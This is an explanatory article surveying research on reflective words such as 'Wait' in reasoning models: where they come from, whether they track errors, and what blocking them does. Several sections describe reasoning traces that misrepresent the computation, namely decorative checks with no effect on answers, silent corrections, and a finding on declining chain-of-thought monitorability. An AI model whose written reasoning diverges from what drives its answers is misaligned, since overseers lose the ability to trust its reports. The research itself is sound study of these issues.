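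## What words such as "Wait" do, and where models get them

A model may write "Wait" because reinforcement learning rewarded it for catching its own errors, or because the word was common in its training text, which can include other models' reasoning. The difference matters for transfer because a model that copied the word may write it in any subject, whether or not it can check its work there.

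### Where the word comes from

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent in its output, which led to reports that the model had learned to re-evaluate its own work. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of "wait" by counting it in the output of 120 models. Their clearest case is the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of its training.

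| Stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After reinforcement learning on the base model | 12.68 | 84.9% |

The word appeared with mid-training, a later phase of pretraining on selected text, which for Olmo 3 included reasoning traces. The comparison shows the stage of training at which the change happened, but it can't show which texts caused it.

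Reinforcement learning rarely led models to write "wait" if they almost never wrote it before. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to such base models. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, although part of that gain arose because the base model handled the prompt format badly. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces started using the word. The exception mostly used "but" and "perhaps" instead, presumably because its traces did.

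When a base model already wrote "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on the word's frequency depended on the recipe. The Olmo developers' recipe made the word about two and a half times as frequent. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own recipe, without a penalty for drifting from that model, and the word became slightly less common. They also fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 traces whose sentences opened with "Wait," until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model never wrote it in about three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word disappeared almost as completely when they gave the model more room to finish its answers, so pressure to be brief doesn't explain the result.

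Large gains in mathematics therefore don't require the word. They may still require checking, because a model can check its work without announcing it.

Base models also sometimes reflect before any training on reasoning. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that the base model Qwen2.5 1.5B reconsidered its work in about 0.6% of its answers to MATH-500, usually in words other than "wait". When they gave it the opening of a solution by a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, cut off just before that version wrote "wait", the base model reflected in 18.6% of cases. The fine-tuned version reflects in nearly every answer, so the base model may have just continued in the same style. The higher rate doesn't show that it had found anything wrong.

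### Does "wait" respond to errors?

If Olmo had learned "wait" only as a turn of phrase, it would write the word as often after correct steps as after wrong ones. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving the model the start of a correct solution, or the same text with one arithmetic error added, and checking whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The base model's use of the word was already linked to errors. Reinforcement learning strengthened the link, but also made the model more likely to write "wait" when nothing was wrong. All the errors were supplied, so the test doesn't show how often the model writes "wait" after its own mistakes.

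It is harder to tell whether models used "wait" before they used it to reflect, because these results begin with the finished base model. The best evidence on earlier stages is a small sample labelled by human experts, who judged 2 of 27 uses of "wait" from the main pretraining stage to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 after mid-training. Some reflective use therefore seems to have appeared along with the word, although nearly half of the later uses had another purpose.

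Reinforcement learning also changed how Olmo used "wait." On one problem, the base model wrote the word 10 times and the final model wrote it 36 times in a solution only slightly longer. The base model used it to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also used it to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." In this one example, the word seems to have shifted from correction toward habit. But it was still linked to errors in the test with added errors, where an error made "wait" 2.4 times as likely before reinforcement learning and 2.9 times as likely after it.

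It is also uncertain whether writing the word makes a model revise. Adding "Wait" after an error had a large effect in *Self-Correction Bench*, but Kou and colleagues added it after correct steps and compared it with the neutral word "Next". According to a language model acting as judge, the final Olmo model revised the step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait" and 5.5% after "Next". A program that looked for changed values found no clear difference. Neither measure was reliable, since the judge agreed poorly with human labels and a check confirmed only 5 of 50 changes the program flagged.

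Other studies of reflection also rely on such judges, so their counts should be treated with caution. Based on human experts' labels for 60 sentences from Olmo's solutions, the estimated share of sentences containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. Based on the main judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second judge's labels gave estimates close to the human figures.

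### Blocking the words

A direct way to test whether a model needs these words is to stop it from writing them. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called NoWait, which makes it almost impossible for the model to write any of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again". The table shows some results for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

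| Model | Test | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 61.3% → 58.7% | 2,975 → 1,457 |
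| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini (reasoning about images) | 34.8% → 27.5% | 5,734 → 2,269 |

On competition mathematics, answers became 14% to 31% shorter with little change in accuracy. The models attempted each AIME test's 30 problems five times, so a difference of two percentage points is three answers out of 150. But when Wang, Feng and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 40.0%.

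The models also continued to check their work without the words. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and tested its answer in both original equations. With the words available, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

Blocking the words hurt some smaller models more. The versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which learned to reason by imitating larger models, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation depends on these words to structure its reasoning. That would fit Kou and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on traces usually teaches a model to use the word. But the three models are also smaller than the Qwen3 model that lost little, so size could explain the difference.

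*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) added a control that NoWait lacked. It compared blocking a broad list of reflective words with blocking random words and words of similar frequency, in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects.

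| Words blocked | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Reflective words | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| Words of similar frequency | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

Blocking reflective words raised accuracy on three of the four tests, and by more than blocking other words did. But Yu and colleagues limited every answer to 4,096 tokens, while the models in the NoWait study used more than 10,000 per AIME problem. Blocking the words may have helped simply because more answers finished within the limit. Blocking them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, where answers are short. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also did worse on both mathematics tests, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 15.1% to 10.1%.

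Models often still reflected in other words when markers such as "Wait" were blocked. When Yu and colleagues blocked the markers on GSM8K, almost all of the larger model's reflective answers stayed reflective, according to a language model used as a judge. In one answer, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350. Asking a model to avoid the words removed them less reliably than blocking them, and sometimes made it write "wait" more often.

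### Checks that have no effect on the answer

A model can write out a full check of its work and still not use the result. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure this with a true-thinking score, which estimates how much a step affects the model's answer.

They stop the model just after the step, have it answer at once, and record the probability of the answer it would have given after its full reasoning. They then change the numbers in the step slightly and measure the probability again. Next, they repeat both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well. The score is

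½ × (|*P*₁ − *P*₂| + |*P*₃ − *P*₄|).

*P*₁ is the probability with the original step and *P*₂ is the probability with the altered step, both with the earlier working intact. They differ if the answer needs the step. *P*₃ and *P*₄ are the same two probabilities with the earlier working altered. They differ if the step can lead the model to the answer without the intact earlier working.

Suppose a step checks that 9 × 14 = 126. Altering the step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier working is intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when it is not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

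Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it changes the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less (a score of at most 0.005). On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron 3 Super 120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification. In one case, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x*, then reworked the expression to check the result, but the check had almost no effect on its answer.

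Many low-scoring steps seem dispensable. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the Nemotron model's steps, and the model kept most of its accuracy when answering from the rest. But a low score doesn't prove that a check was useless. If a model already gives a right answer a very high probability, confirming the answer can hardly change that probability. Ignoring an altered step may also be reasonable, because its new numbers no longer agree with the rest of the working.

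Stronger evidence of empty checking comes from cases in which the model needed the check to reach the right answer. Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier steps to lead to a wrong answer, but left a correct self-verification in place. In some cases the model still gave the wrong answer. They then shifted the model's activations during the check towards the pattern found in high-scoring steps. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of those cases, which shows that the check had contained useful information that the model wasn't using.

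### Corrections that leave no words

A model can also do the opposite and correct its answer without correcting its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started models' reasoning with an arithmetic error written by GPT-5, let the models continue, and scored the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final reply. In one example, the error 3 + 4 = 6 led the reasoning to conclude $20, but the final reply gave the correct answer, $18.

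Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often corrected errors silently. On GSM8K problems with an added error, their reasoning ended in the wrong answer but their reply was right in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they silently corrected the error in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected more of the GSM8K errors openly (42.7%) than silently (20.1%).

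Phan and colleagues found that silent correction also occurred on new problems, which suggests that the models weren't just recalling memorised answers to well-known ones. It persisted even when the researchers hid the question and left only the flawed reasoning, which suggests that the models weren't just ignoring their reasoning and solving the question again in the reply. This doesn't fully rule out a fresh calculation, because a model that reads 3 + 4 = 6 can add 3 and 4 again without recognising that the earlier sum was wrong.

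Silent correction was much rarer when the errors were the models' own. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning ended in a wrong answer 17.5% of the time, and its reply was right in only about one in nine of those cases. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, recalculating probably fixes an added error but repeats the model's own mistake.

A silent correction is also incomplete for the user, because it fixes the answer without retracting the earlier one. Anyone who reads the reasoning will find a conclusion that differs from the final answer.

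The models' activations suggest that silent correction has something in common with spoken correction. Phan and colleagues averaged the difference between activations during silently corrected replies and ordinary correct ones, which gave them a direction in each model's activations. When they translated this direction into the model's vocabulary, the words most strongly associated with it included "Wait" and "However" for one model and "Nope" and "Actually" for another. Shifting Qwen3-4B's activations along the direction raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with added errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to just above 50%.

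### Evidence that turning points can be real

When a model's text changes direction, the answer it is about to give sometimes changes too. Boppana and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about Python 3. Their probe for the model's final answer at first predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% after the model had reasoned about each option. When the model then wrote that the two versions differ, the probe's prediction changed.

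To test this more widely, they separated out the responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, which were 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 answers to general-knowledge questions. Turning points such as reconsiderations and sudden realisations occurred in 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% of the steps in the others. They therefore still occur when the model's answer seems settled, at about half the rate, although the paper's summary describes them as almost exclusive to responses with large changes in belief.

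The timing is also inconsistent. On the general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in writing soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this didn't hold on harder science questions. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, turning points tended to come before the shifts, and the pattern changed with the length of text that Boppana and colleagues compared. So a turning point doesn't reliably mark when the model's internal answer changed.

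Zhu and colleagues also controlled how much a model reflects. They compared activations just before "wait" with activations at similar punctuation not followed by reflection, and used the average difference as a direction representing reflection. Strengthening it raised accuracy by up to 12% on reasoning benchmarks. Suppressing it shortened answers by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. This suggests that reflection can help, but that much of the reflection these models write is unnecessary.

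As models improve, the written trace may become a poorer guide to their reasoning. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*).

### Markers outside mathematics

The presence or absence of a word such as "Wait" doesn't prove whether a model corrected an error. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, but researchers have tested parts of this claim in other domains.

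Models also write "wait" in other subjects, though how often depends on the model and the prompt. Kou and colleagues gave models 500 MMLU-Pro questions on physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. The Olmo model trained with reinforcement learning directly from its base model wrote "wait" 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 17.10 on GSM8K. The science prompt began with five worked examples, and the model may have copied their style. With the same prompt, a version of Olmo that first had supervised fine-tuning wrote the word 2.34 times per 1,000 tokens, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote it 4.10 times.

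Blocking markers had mixed effects outside mathematics. The larger model in Yu and colleagues' study improved on both general tests, possibly because of the length limit. In the NoWait study, accuracy fell slightly on graduate-level science questions and by as much as 7 points on questions about images. The losses on images may have been larger because looking at a picture again can provide new evidence, but the study didn't test this.

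Phan and colleagues also tested their direction, which came from grade-school mathematics, on BIG-Bench Mistake, which asks models to find the faulty step in various kinds of logical reasoning. Pushing Qwen3-4B along the direction helped it find the error in 56% of faulty solutions, up from 52%. This is modest evidence that something used in detecting errors carries over to other subjects. In some tests, the same push also made the model more likely to find fault with correct solutions.

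None of these studies measured how blocking words such as "Wait" affects the rates of repair and harmful revision outside mathematics. They also didn't test agents, which could write "Wait" before rechecking a log or before repeating a confident claim that a booking is cancelled.
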